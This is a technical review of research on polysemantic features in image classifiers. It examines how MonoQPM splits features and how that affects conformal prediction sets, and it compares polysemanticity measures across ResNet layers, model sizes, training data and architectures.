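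Planting a concept would provide the missing test of MonoQPM's count. Someone could paste the same yellow triangle into every photograph of 20 bird species and 20 car models, train a QPM with one feature assigned to exactly those 40 classes, and confirm that the feature stops firing when the triangle is removed. That feature would encode only one concept, the triangle. Bird and car photographs would still activate the earlier channels very differently, so MonoQPM would probably count at least two concepts.

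## What splitting features does to predictions on birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet

Norrenbrock and colleagues had no features whose number of concepts they knew, so they needed another way to show that MonoQPM splits features in sensible places. Their main evidence is that the split model can list fewer candidate classes and still include the right one as often as before. Its accuracy stays the same because the split never changes the model's first choice.

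### Prediction sets and fuzziness

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a list of candidate classes, called a prediction set. The user picks an error rate, such as 20%, and the method guarantees that at least 80% of prediction sets will contain the correct class on average. It needs some labelled photographs that played no part in training, the calibration set, and it assumes that new photographs come from the same source. There are three steps:

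1. Choose a score that measures how badly a class fits a photograph.
2. Compute this score for the correct class of every calibration photograph, and find the value that about 80% of the scores do not exceed.
3. For a new photograph, list every class whose score is no higher than that value.

Norrenbrock and colleagues use two scores. If $\hat{z}_y$ is the probability that the model gives to class $y$, they are

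$$s_{\text{THR}} = -\hat{z}_y, \qquad s_{\text{APS}} = \sum_{i:\, \hat{z}_i \ge \hat{z}_y} \hat{z}_i$$

The threshold method (THR) lists every class above a fixed probability. Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), instead scores each class by adding up the probabilities from the most likely class down to that one. THR is designed to meet a target error rate on average over all photographs. APS is also designed to keep the error rate close to that target for hard photographs, although no method can guarantee this without strong assumptions.

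Take a made-up model with five classes and nine calibration photographs. On six of them the model ranks the correct class first, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55, and the APS scores are the same numbers. On the other three the correct class has a probability of only 0.30, 0.25 or 0.15, and the APS scores are 0.85, 0.93 and 0.99. A new photograph shows a Western Gull:

| Class | Probability | APS score | APS p-value | THR p-value |
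|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Gull | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| California Gull | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sedan | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Coupe | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Van | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The p-value of a class is the share of photographs, counting the new one, on which the correct class fits at least as badly as this class fits the new photograph. Five of the nine calibration photographs have an APS score of 0.80 or more, so the California Gull's p-value is (5 + 1) / 10, or 0.6. At an error rate of 20%, the prediction set contains every class with a p-value above 0.2. The APS set contains both gulls and the sedan, while the THR set has only the Western Gull.

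Fuzziness is the sum of the p-values of the wrong classes, which *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) calls "observed fuzziness". It equals the number of wrong classes in the prediction set, averaged over all error rates from 0 to 100%. Here it is 1.2 for APS and 0.5 for THR. The California Gull is in the APS set at any error rate below 60%, so it contributes 0.6 of the 1.2.

### How a mixed feature lengthens the list

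Suppose that one of the Western Gull's features also serves the three car classes, because it responds to pale wings and to some part of a car. The photograph of the gull activates the feature and raises the scores of all the classes that use it. If only concept $c$ is present, the error in the class scores is

$$\Delta z^d = f_d \cdot \big(\mathbb{1}^{\mathcal{Y}^d} - \mathbb{1}^{\mathcal{Y}^c}\big)$$

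$\mathcal{Y}^d$ is the set of classes that use feature $d$, and $\mathcal{Y}^c$ is the subset that share the concept. Each $\mathbb{1}$ is a vector with a 1 for every class in its set and a 0 for the rest. So a class that uses the feature but doesn't share the concept gets a score that is too high by $f_d$.

Splitting the feature removes this error. Let it be 1.8 for each car, which multiplies the car's weight in the softmax by about six. Without it, the table changes to:

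| Class | Probability | APS score | APS p-value | THR p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Gull | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| California Gull | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sedan | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Coupe | 0.012 | 0.992 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Van | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

APS fuzziness falls from 1.2 to 0.6, while THR fuzziness stays at 0.5. The California Gull accounts for most of the APS improvement, although its own score did not change. Its APS score is one minus the total probability of the classes ranked below it, so activation that leaks to the cars makes the gull look more plausible. THR uses only the gull's own probability, which barely changed.

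With hundreds of classes, many small probabilities at the bottom of the ranking can add up in the same way. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) tested nine ImageNet classifiers and found that APS produced larger sets on average than a naive method, and much larger ones than a version of APS that penalizes set size.

The example keeps the calibration scores fixed, but in practice splitting changes them too, so it doesn't always help. A bad split can make the lists longer, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration photographs also go through the split model.

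### Results for ResNet-50

Norrenbrock and colleagues set aside ten test photographs per class for calibration and measured fuzziness on the rest. Each arrow in the table runs from the unsplit QPM to MonoQPM:

| Dataset | Classes per feature | Concepts per feature | APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 20 | 2.58 | 2.75 → 1.97 | 1.18 → 1.03 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
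| Stanford Cars | 20 | 2.38 | 1.92 → 1.47 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| CUBCars | 40 | 2.64 | 3.82 → 2.69 | 1.31 → 1.18 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 4.93 | 20.46 → 16.45 | 9.73 → 9.33 | 1.35 → 1.36 |

APS fuzziness falls by 20 to 30%, and THR fuzziness by 4 to 13%. The difference is larger at some error rates. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's APS sets are 66% as long as the QPM's when both must include the right class 88% of the time.

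The negative log-likelihood hardly changes, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, and leakage to low-ranked classes reduces that probability very little. The correct class also stays at about the same rank. On CUB-2011, the share of photographs with the right species among the top five predictions falls by 0.04 percentage points, and the share with it among the top ten rises by 0.16 points. So the gain comes mainly from making wrong classes less plausible.

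Fuzziness is useful for comparing a model with its own split version, but it can't rank different models by how polysemantic they are. The dense ResNet-50 for ImageNet, before its conversion into a QPM, has an APS fuzziness of 5.49, far below MonoQPM's 16.45. This doesn't show that its 2,048 features are purer, because it has many more weights with which to tell classes apart. On the three smaller datasets, MonoQPM does slightly better than the dense network on APS and clearly worse on THR.

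### Aircraft, and models of other sizes

Norrenbrock and colleagues also varied the number of features in the model and the number assigned to each class, and added FGVC-Aircraft. MonoQPM found more than two concepts per feature on average in every configuration on all four datasets. The fuzziness figures below are averages over the configurations, as a percentage of the unsplit QPM's:

| Dataset | APS fuzziness | Configurations where APS improved | THR fuzziness | Configurations where THR improved |
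|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 77.7% | 100% | 92.4% | 88% |
| Stanford Cars | 80.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 94% |
| CUBCars | 74.3% | 100% | 89.1% | 100% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 76.8% | 100% | 96.0% | 94% |

The number of concepts generally rose with the number of classes per feature. A QPM for 200 species with five features per class uses each feature for 20 species if it has 50 features, and for 40 if it has 25. The number of concepts may well rise because features encode extra concepts for the extra classes. But the trend could also arise because more classes bring more photographs, and choosing the number of clusters by BIC tends to give more clusters in larger samples when the clusters aren't bell-shaped.

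CUBCars doesn't fit the trend well. A typical feature there serves about 20 bird species and 20 car models. Features that serve 20 species average 2.58 concepts when the dataset contains only birds, and features that serve 20 car models average 2.38 when it contains only cars. If birds and cars share no concepts, a feature that serves both groups should have about five, but MonoQPM finds 2.64. Either the features learned on CUBCars encode fewer concepts within each group, or the large difference between birds and cars dominates the single direction in which MonoQPM looks for clusters and hides the smaller differences within each group. If the second explanation is right, the count for a group of birds depends on what else is in the dataset.

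### Where splitting hurts

The results for other networks are more mixed:

| Network and dataset | Concepts per feature | APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CUB-2011 | 2.41 | 3.06 → 2.25 | 1.50 → 1.34 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| ResNet-34, Stanford Cars | 2.07 | 2.57 → 1.91 | 1.15 → 1.08 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| ResNet-34, CUBCars | 2.74 | 5.16 → 3.53 | 2.04 → 1.87 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
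| Inception-v3, CUB-2011 | 3.58 | 3.81 → 3.28 | 1.97 → 1.88 | 0.85 → 0.89 |
| Inception-v3, Stanford Cars | 4.05 | 2.37 → 2.07 | 1.50 → 1.53 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Inception-v3, CUBCars | 2.48 | 4.79 → 3.94 | 3.00 → 2.87 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Swin-tiny, CUB-2011 | not reported | 1.56 → 1.38 | 1.33 → 1.36 | 0.81 → 0.87 |

ResNet-34 behaves much like ResNet-50. On Inception-v3, splitting worsens the log-likelihood for birds and cars, and also worsens THR fuzziness for cars. Swin-tiny, a small vision transformer, gets worse on both measures. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that Swin doesn't use ReLU, which MonoQPM relies on to record which channels are active.

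The log-likelihood can get worse because the split model relies on its first prediction. When that prediction is wrong, the correct class can lose activation that should have counted toward it. The log-likelihood penalizes such cases heavily, even if they are few. On Inception-v3, splitting raises the share of bird photographs with the correct species in the top five by 0.61 percentage points, so the harm probably comes from a minority of photographs.

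ResNet-50 may also have had an advantage because Norrenbrock and colleagues tuned the threshold for assigning classes to concepts on ResNet-50 QPMs, although they used different training runs for the tuning.

### Do the classes in each part look more alike?

On CUBCars, MonoQPM separates birds from cars perfectly in all three convolutional networks. For a check that also works within one dataset, Norrenbrock and colleagues used DINOv3. They masked each test photograph to leave mainly the part that activated the feature, embedded the result, and averaged the embeddings for each class. They then computed the cosine similarity between classes that share a concept. For birds, they made a similar comparison using the 312 attributes that people had annotated in CUB-2011, such as bill shape and wing colour. In ResNet-50, the average similarities were:

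| Model | DINOv3, CUB-2011 | DINOv3, CUBCars | Human attributes, CUB-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit QPM | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| MonoQPM | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Class-clustering baseline, two concepts | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Class-clustering baseline, three concepts | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Dividing the classes at random would leave these averages roughly unchanged, so MonoQPM's groups contain classes that look alike. But the baseline, which groups similar classes without examining what activates the feature, does as well or better. Grouping gulls with gulls and sparrows with sparrows would raise the similarity even for a feature that detects the eye of every bird. The check is therefore evidence that the classes within each group are similar, but not that the feature encodes a different concept for each group.

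### Cleaner features or just sharper predictions?

Because the top class always keeps all its activation, splitting can increase its lead but never reduce it. Part of the gain could come from this sharpening, regardless of what the features detect.

Researchers usually sharpen or soften predictions by dividing all the class scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ below 1 makes the model more confident and a $T$ above 1 makes it less so, but the order of the classes stays the same. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, varied the temperature of VGG16, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet. Lowering it from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from about 20 classes to 5. That is a much larger improvement than MonoQPM's, and it uses no information about concepts.

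Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, softened the predictions of a ResNet-152 with a temperature of 1.23. At an error rate of 10%, the average APS set grew from 6.3 classes to 11.1, while the average THR set (they call the method LAC) barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.92. In their explanation, APS sets grow because softening lowers the scores of typical photographs, which have one dominant class, more than those of the hard photographs that set the threshold.

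Sharpening a model's predictions doesn't always shrink its APS sets. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) describes a model for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, whose APS sets grew from 17.3 to 58.6 classes as further training made the model more certain. A fair comparison with MonoQPM therefore requires testing a range of temperatures.

On CUB-2011, Norrenbrock and colleagues divided the unsplit QPM's scores by different temperatures and found that APS and THR fuzziness moved in opposite directions, so improving one made the other worse. MonoQPM improved both, so uniform sharpening can't fully explain its results. The THR results are smaller but more important, because sharpening alone would improve APS and make THR worse. This is the pattern for Inception-v3 on Stanford Cars and Swin-tiny on CUB-2011, so those two APS gains are weak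 evidence about concepts.

### The missing random split

A temperature scales the gaps between all class scores by the same factor, while MonoQPM widens only some of them, mostly those between the top class and classes unlike it. A closer control would divide each feature's classes at random into groups of the same sizes as MonoQPM's and use the same rule to choose the active group. Neither the MonoQPM paper nor its appendix includes this control.

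A random split could shorten or lengthen the list, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger. If a feature detects only pale plumage and 20 species use it, a random split would divide them into two groups of ten. When the model correctly ranks a Western Gull first, the ten wrong species in the other group lose the activation, which should shorten the list. But the model ranks the wrong species first on about 15% of CUB-2011 photographs. If the correct species also uses the feature, it has about an even chance of losing the activation in those cases, which should lengthen the list.

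Random splits have helped in another setting. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a small network with eight neurons on a logic task made up of eight clauses, each of which is true only if four particular inputs are all on. They then divided every neuron in two without adding connections, and trained the network further:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
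| Original | 78.7% |
| Neurons split at random | 88.7% |
| Neurons split so that each clause's inputs stay together | 99.4% |

Almost half of the improvement required no knowledge of the clauses. Kong and colleagues attribute this part to fewer collisions between clauses on the same neuron. The proportion may differ for MonoQPM, which leaves the network frozen, but the result shows why an improvement after splitting is weak evidence that the split matched the concepts.

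The method of Bağcı and colleagues splits a neuron into parts that always add up to its original activation. The network's outputs therefore stay exactly the same, so this way of splitting neurons can't be tested by measuring changes in predictions.

The MonoQPM paper's closest substitute for a random split is a version that replaces the record of active channels with DINOv3 embeddings of patches from the whole photograph, weighted by the feature's activation map. On CUB-2011, this version finds 2.73 concepts per feature, close to MonoQPM's 2.58, but APS fuzziness rises from 2.75 to 3.52 and THR fuzziness from 1.18 to 2.56. At least for birds, then, it is harmful to split features into about the same number of parts but in the wrong places. On CUBCars, the same version lowers APS fuzziness from 3.82 to 2.92, most of the way to MonoQPM's 2.69, and leaves THR fuzziness at 1.31.

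The class-clustering baseline tests whether any grouping of similar classes would work as well. With two concepts per feature in ResNet-50, its APS fuzziness is almost the same as MonoQPM's on CUB-2011 (2.00) and CUBCars (2.71), and better on Stanford Cars (1.39). Class similarity is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the APS gain. MonoQPM does better on THR for birds and aircraft. Across the model sizes, it lowers THR fuzziness by about 8% on CUB-2011 and 4% on FGVC-Aircraft, while the baseline raises it by about 4% and 5%. This may be because MonoQPM finds better groups, or because it lets a class belong to several concepts and so does less damage by removing activation less often.

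Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest using the network's internal activations, instead of its top class, to decide which concept is present. This would allow a stronger test because the split could then change the top class. If accuracy rose, sharpening could not be the reason, because sharpening never changes the top class.

### Evidence of mixing, but not of a number

The ResNet results are good evidence that many QPM features combine groups of classes that the network can tell apart. On CUBCars, where those groups are birds and cars, it is hard to call this anything but polysemanticity. Within birds, a feature that combines two distinguishable groups of species could instead encode a single concept they share, such as pale plumage.

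The size of the gain doesn't indicate how many concepts there are. On both CUBCars and CUB-2011, different rules for choosing the number of clusters gave very different counts but almost the same fuzziness. Across networks, higher counts don't correspond to larger gains either. On Stanford Cars, Inception-v3 has 4.05 concepts per feature and an APS gain of 13%, while ResNet-34 has 2.07 concepts per feature and a gain of 26%. If the extra concepts in Inception-v3 were real and caused interference, separating them should have helped more.

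All these figures come from one research group and one kind of classifier, the QPM. Its classes have to share a few features, while an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and can cancel unwanted responses with negative weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues expect separating the concepts in such dense networks to shorten prediction sets too, but they have not tested this.

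## Which layers and networks are most polysemantic

Norrenbrock and colleagues found polysemantic features in every architecture they turned into a QPM, but they counted concepts only in the final features. Other researchers have compared the stages of a single network, networks of different sizes, and networks with different designs or training data. Most of them used scores instead of counts, and the two scores that cover several stages of a ResNet lead to opposite conclusions about whether polysemanticity increases with depth.

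### The last stage or the third?

Gupta and Kumar computed the Polysemanticity Index for every channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4. The median channel in layer4 scored higher than 75% of the channels in layer3. They compared about 3,000 channels, so chance can't explain a difference this large. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth, although they didn't test the first two stages.

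In *CoE*, Yu and colleagues compared all four stages of ResNet-152. Their polysemanticity score, CPE, rises when GPT-4o describes a channel's patches in many different words. CPE peaks in the third stage. The number of concept atoms, or distinct words, per channel is also highest there, at 18.3, and lowest in the last stage, at 12.7.

The disagreement more likely comes from the measures than from the choice of network. Yu and colleagues also applied CPE to a ResNet-50, and there too the last of the four stages had the lowest score. But the Polysemanticity Index gives the last stage of a ResNet-50 a higher score than the stage before it.

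### How each score could produce its own trend

One of the three parts of the Polysemanticity Index measures how well a channel's clusters match the class labels. Channels in layer4 feed the class scores directly, so their patches often fall into a few classes. Gupta and Kumar report that the top-scoring channels in layer4 tend to respond to things like dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. In layer3, the top-scoring channels tend to respond to textures such as fur and stripes, or to patterns such as latticework and arches, which occur in many classes.

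CPE has the opposite tendency because GPT-4o must give three words for every patch. If a channel responds to lobsters, the same three words fit every time. If it responds to fur, the patches may show a bear in a river, a dog on a sofa and a coat on a hanger. GPT-4o can repeat "fur" for each patch, but the other two words will vary.

Two made-up channels with two concepts each show the effect. One responds to cars from a single class and cats from a single class, and GPT-4o describes all the cars in the same three words and all the cats in another three. The other responds to fur and latticework, with every patch from a different class, and GPT-4o adds two new words for each patch. If the clusters are equally well separated and equally easy to name, the scores are:

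| Channel | Concepts | Polysemanticity Index | Concept atoms | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and cats | 2 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Fur and latticework | 2 | 0.32 | 32 | 0.90 |

The index is twice as high for the channel that responds to cars and cats as for the one that responds to fur and latticework, because the fur and latticework channel matches classes no better than chance. That channel has a higher CPE and five times as many atoms. If channels like it are more common in the third stage, and channels like the car and cat one are more common in the last, both published trends could appear without any change in the number of concepts per channel.

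The class labels are probably not the only reason the index rises. Separation between clusters and distinctness in words also differed from chance more clearly in layer4 than in layer3. But three quarters of the words in the prompts are class names, so the distinctness score may also favour late layers. Gupta and Kumar suggest that deeper layers pack complex concepts into fewer neurons by superposition. That explanation doesn't fit ResNet-50 well, since layer4 has twice as many channels as layer3.

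Yu and colleagues think that networks represent both elementary textures and abstract concepts cleanly, and that the middle layers capture more ambiguous content. The padding in the CPE formula contributes to this pattern by lowering the scores of channels with very uniform descriptions, which are most common in the first and last stages. Padding can't be the whole explanation, because the number of atoms doesn't depend on it and is also lowest in the last stage.

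Human ratings showed a similar dip in vision transformers, where units in the early and late layers were generally easier to interpret than those in the middle. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) rated 640 images of neurons and sparse autoencoder features per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind of unit each image showed. Sixteen people from outside the field also took part. Some middle-layer features responded to the space between two objects, or to vanishing points.

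A feature for vanishing points encodes only one concept, but GPT-4o might describe its patches as corridors, railway tracks and streets. The ratings therefore support the claim that units in the middle of a network are hard to describe, but not that they encode more concepts. The same doubt applies to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which calls many neurons in intermediate layers polysemantic. One of its examples, neuron 511 in layer3 of a ResNet-50, receives labels for parts of interiors and for black-and-white pictures, but both labels could describe the same photographs.

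Other evidence suggests that late layers are the most polysemantic. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) cites work on vision transformers in which the last layer encoded more concepts than the early and middle ones. But this finding is about whole layers, and a layer can encode more concepts either because each unit encodes several or because more units encode different ones.

Researchers could compare the four stages of a ResNet more fairly with the Visual Polysemanticity Score, which uses neither class labels nor words and instead clusters DINOv2 embeddings of the relevant image regions. DINOv2 may still separate objects more cleanly than textures, so they would also need to mix patches from known channels in each stage and check that the score detects the mixtures equally well in all four.

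### Deeper ResNets

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, whether CPE rose or fell with the number of layers in a ResNet depended on how they chose the patches. Their main method used the images on which a channel contributed most to the network's output. With this method, CPE rose with depth, and they concluded that more complex networks are more polysemantic. When they used the images that activated the channel most strongly, CPE fell with depth.

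They prefer the first method because earlier work found that it gives more faithful explanations. But the two methods measure different things, and both trends could be real. In a deeper ResNet, the images that activate a channel most may look more alike, while the channel contributes to decisions about a wider range of things. MonoQPM's counts are inconclusive. They are higher for ResNet-50 than for ResNet-34 on birds and on cars, but slightly lower on the two combined.

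### Rosetta neurons and model size

An average over a whole network may also hide opposite trends in different groups of neurons. Dravid and colleagues looked for such groups in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and language models with up to 30 billion. They separated "Rosetta neurons", which respond in much the same way in independently trained networks, from all the others. Their vision models are all transformers, and a neuron here is a single unit in an MLP layer, which processes each image position separately.

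To find Rosetta neurons in vision models, researchers generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model and showed them to a second network such as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They recorded the activations of both networks at matching positions in each image and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match.

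The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than network size, roughly in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which concepts compete for neurons. Let $w_r$ be the importance of the concept with rank $r$, meaning how much it helps to reduce the network's error. Let $s_r$ be its isolation, which compares the concept's signal in its best neuron with the interference from other concepts there. A network with $N$ neurons has a limited budget of isolation, and distributes it to achieve

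$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making a mixed concept cleaner helps more than making a clean one cleaner still. If importance falls with rank as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, the best distribution is

$$s_r = \max\left(0,\ \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1\right)$$

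Concepts beyond the cut-off rank $r_0$ get no isolation at all and remain in superposition. Take a $\beta$ of 2 and a small network with a cut-off at rank 10. With four times as many neurons, the cut-off moves to rank 19:

| Rank of the concept | Isolation in the small network | Isolation with four times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 360 |
| 5 | 3 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.6 |
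| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a concept needs an isolation of at least 3 for its neuron to be a Rosetta neuron, one with a recognisable match in another network. Five concepts qualify in the small network and nine in the large one. Their average isolation rises from 28 to 61, so Rosetta neurons become cleaner. The model also assumes that the total number of concepts grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so most of the additional concepts share neurons, and the average isolation of concepts without a Rosetta neuron approaches zero.

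Dravid and colleagues tested this prediction on OpenCLIP models of several sizes. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly, along with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether the images shared a single coherent visual feature. At each size they used five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five matching sets of other neurons. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 labeled a larger share of the Rosetta neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of the others. A second measure, which they also applied to language models, gave the same pattern.

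GPT-5.4 gave a yes-or-no judgement, so a neuron with two concepts counts the same as one with ten. The test can also miss concepts that excite a neuron only moderately, because they may not appear among the 20 strongest images. Dravid and colleagues treat these measures as proxies, suitable for comparing groups of neurons but not for establishing exactly how many neurons are monosemantic.

If Rosetta neurons are a small minority, the average neuron could become more polysemantic even as the Rosetta neurons become less so. Suppose their share falls from 10% to 5% as a network grows. If the monosemantic share rises from 60% to 80% among Rosetta neurons and falls from 40% to 30% among the rest, the overall figure drops from 42% to 32.5%. That would be consistent with the rise in CPE in deeper ResNets, but the comparison would be between different kinds of network. ResNet-152 has more blocks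 than ResNet-50 but no more channels at the end of each stage, so the competition for neurons may work differently there.

### Training data

Yu and colleagues found higher CPE in CLIP's ResNet-50 than in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They suggest that each CLIP channel may have to cover more concepts because CLIP learned from a much wider range of images and text. Their other explanation is that the patches came from ImageNet, which doesn't match CLIP's training data. A channel that detects something rare in ImageNet would then be left with 15 loosely related images, and GPT-4o would describe them in many different words.

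Under the second explanation, CLIP would have a higher CPE even if its channels were no more polysemantic. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by choosing the patches for CLIP from a broader collection of images and checking whether the gap narrows.

Crabbé and colleagues also found that the number of concepts per direction in CLIP models varied with the training data. But they didn't compare directions in CLIP with channels in an ImageNet classifier, so CPE is still the only evidence for the claim that CLIP's channels are more polysemantic.

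### Convolutional networks and transformers

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work to state that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but their own experiments cover only transformers. Lee and colleagues present SPICE, which works on both, as the first systematic comparison of the two, but they don't say in their abstract which is more polysemantic.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, looked at a related question, which is how many features a network needs to reach its decision. For each photograph, they ranked the features feeding the final layer by their contribution to the predicted class. They then added the contributions one at a time, starting with the largest, until these features alone produced the same prediction:

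| Network | Type | Activation function | Final features | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ReLU | 2,048 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | GELU | 768 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | GELU | 1,024 | 4 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | GELU | 768 | 7 |

Geng and colleagues also blurred parts of the photographs to find which regions kept a feature active. In their examples, ViT tended to use more features for each visual concept, while ResNet's features were sparser and more distinct. They suggest two possible causes but haven't tested either. One is the activation function, since GELU lets some negative values through and ReLU doesn't. The other is the difference between convolution and attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions.

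The medians fit the first explanation better, because ConvNeXt is convolutional but needs more features than ViT. The number of final features could also matter. ResNet-50 has the most, so its features have more room to specialise in a few classes.

Using several features per concept can lead to several concepts per feature, but it doesn't have to. If a network represented 1,000 concepts with three of its 768 features each, the average feature would help encode about four concepts. If it had 2,048 features and used one per concept, the average would be less than one. Geng and colleagues didn't count the concepts in each network, so their results don't establish whether this happens.

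ResNet's more distinct features can still respond to more than one concept. Feature 1878 responds to fox ears and church tops, which Geng and colleagues treat as evidence of polysemanticity, though they note that both are triangular. Fox ears also activate feature 170. Some features contribute to hundreds of classes. One in ConvNeXt was among the features needed in at least 1% of the images for 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and one in Swin for 327. Such a feature could encode many concepts or a single very common one.
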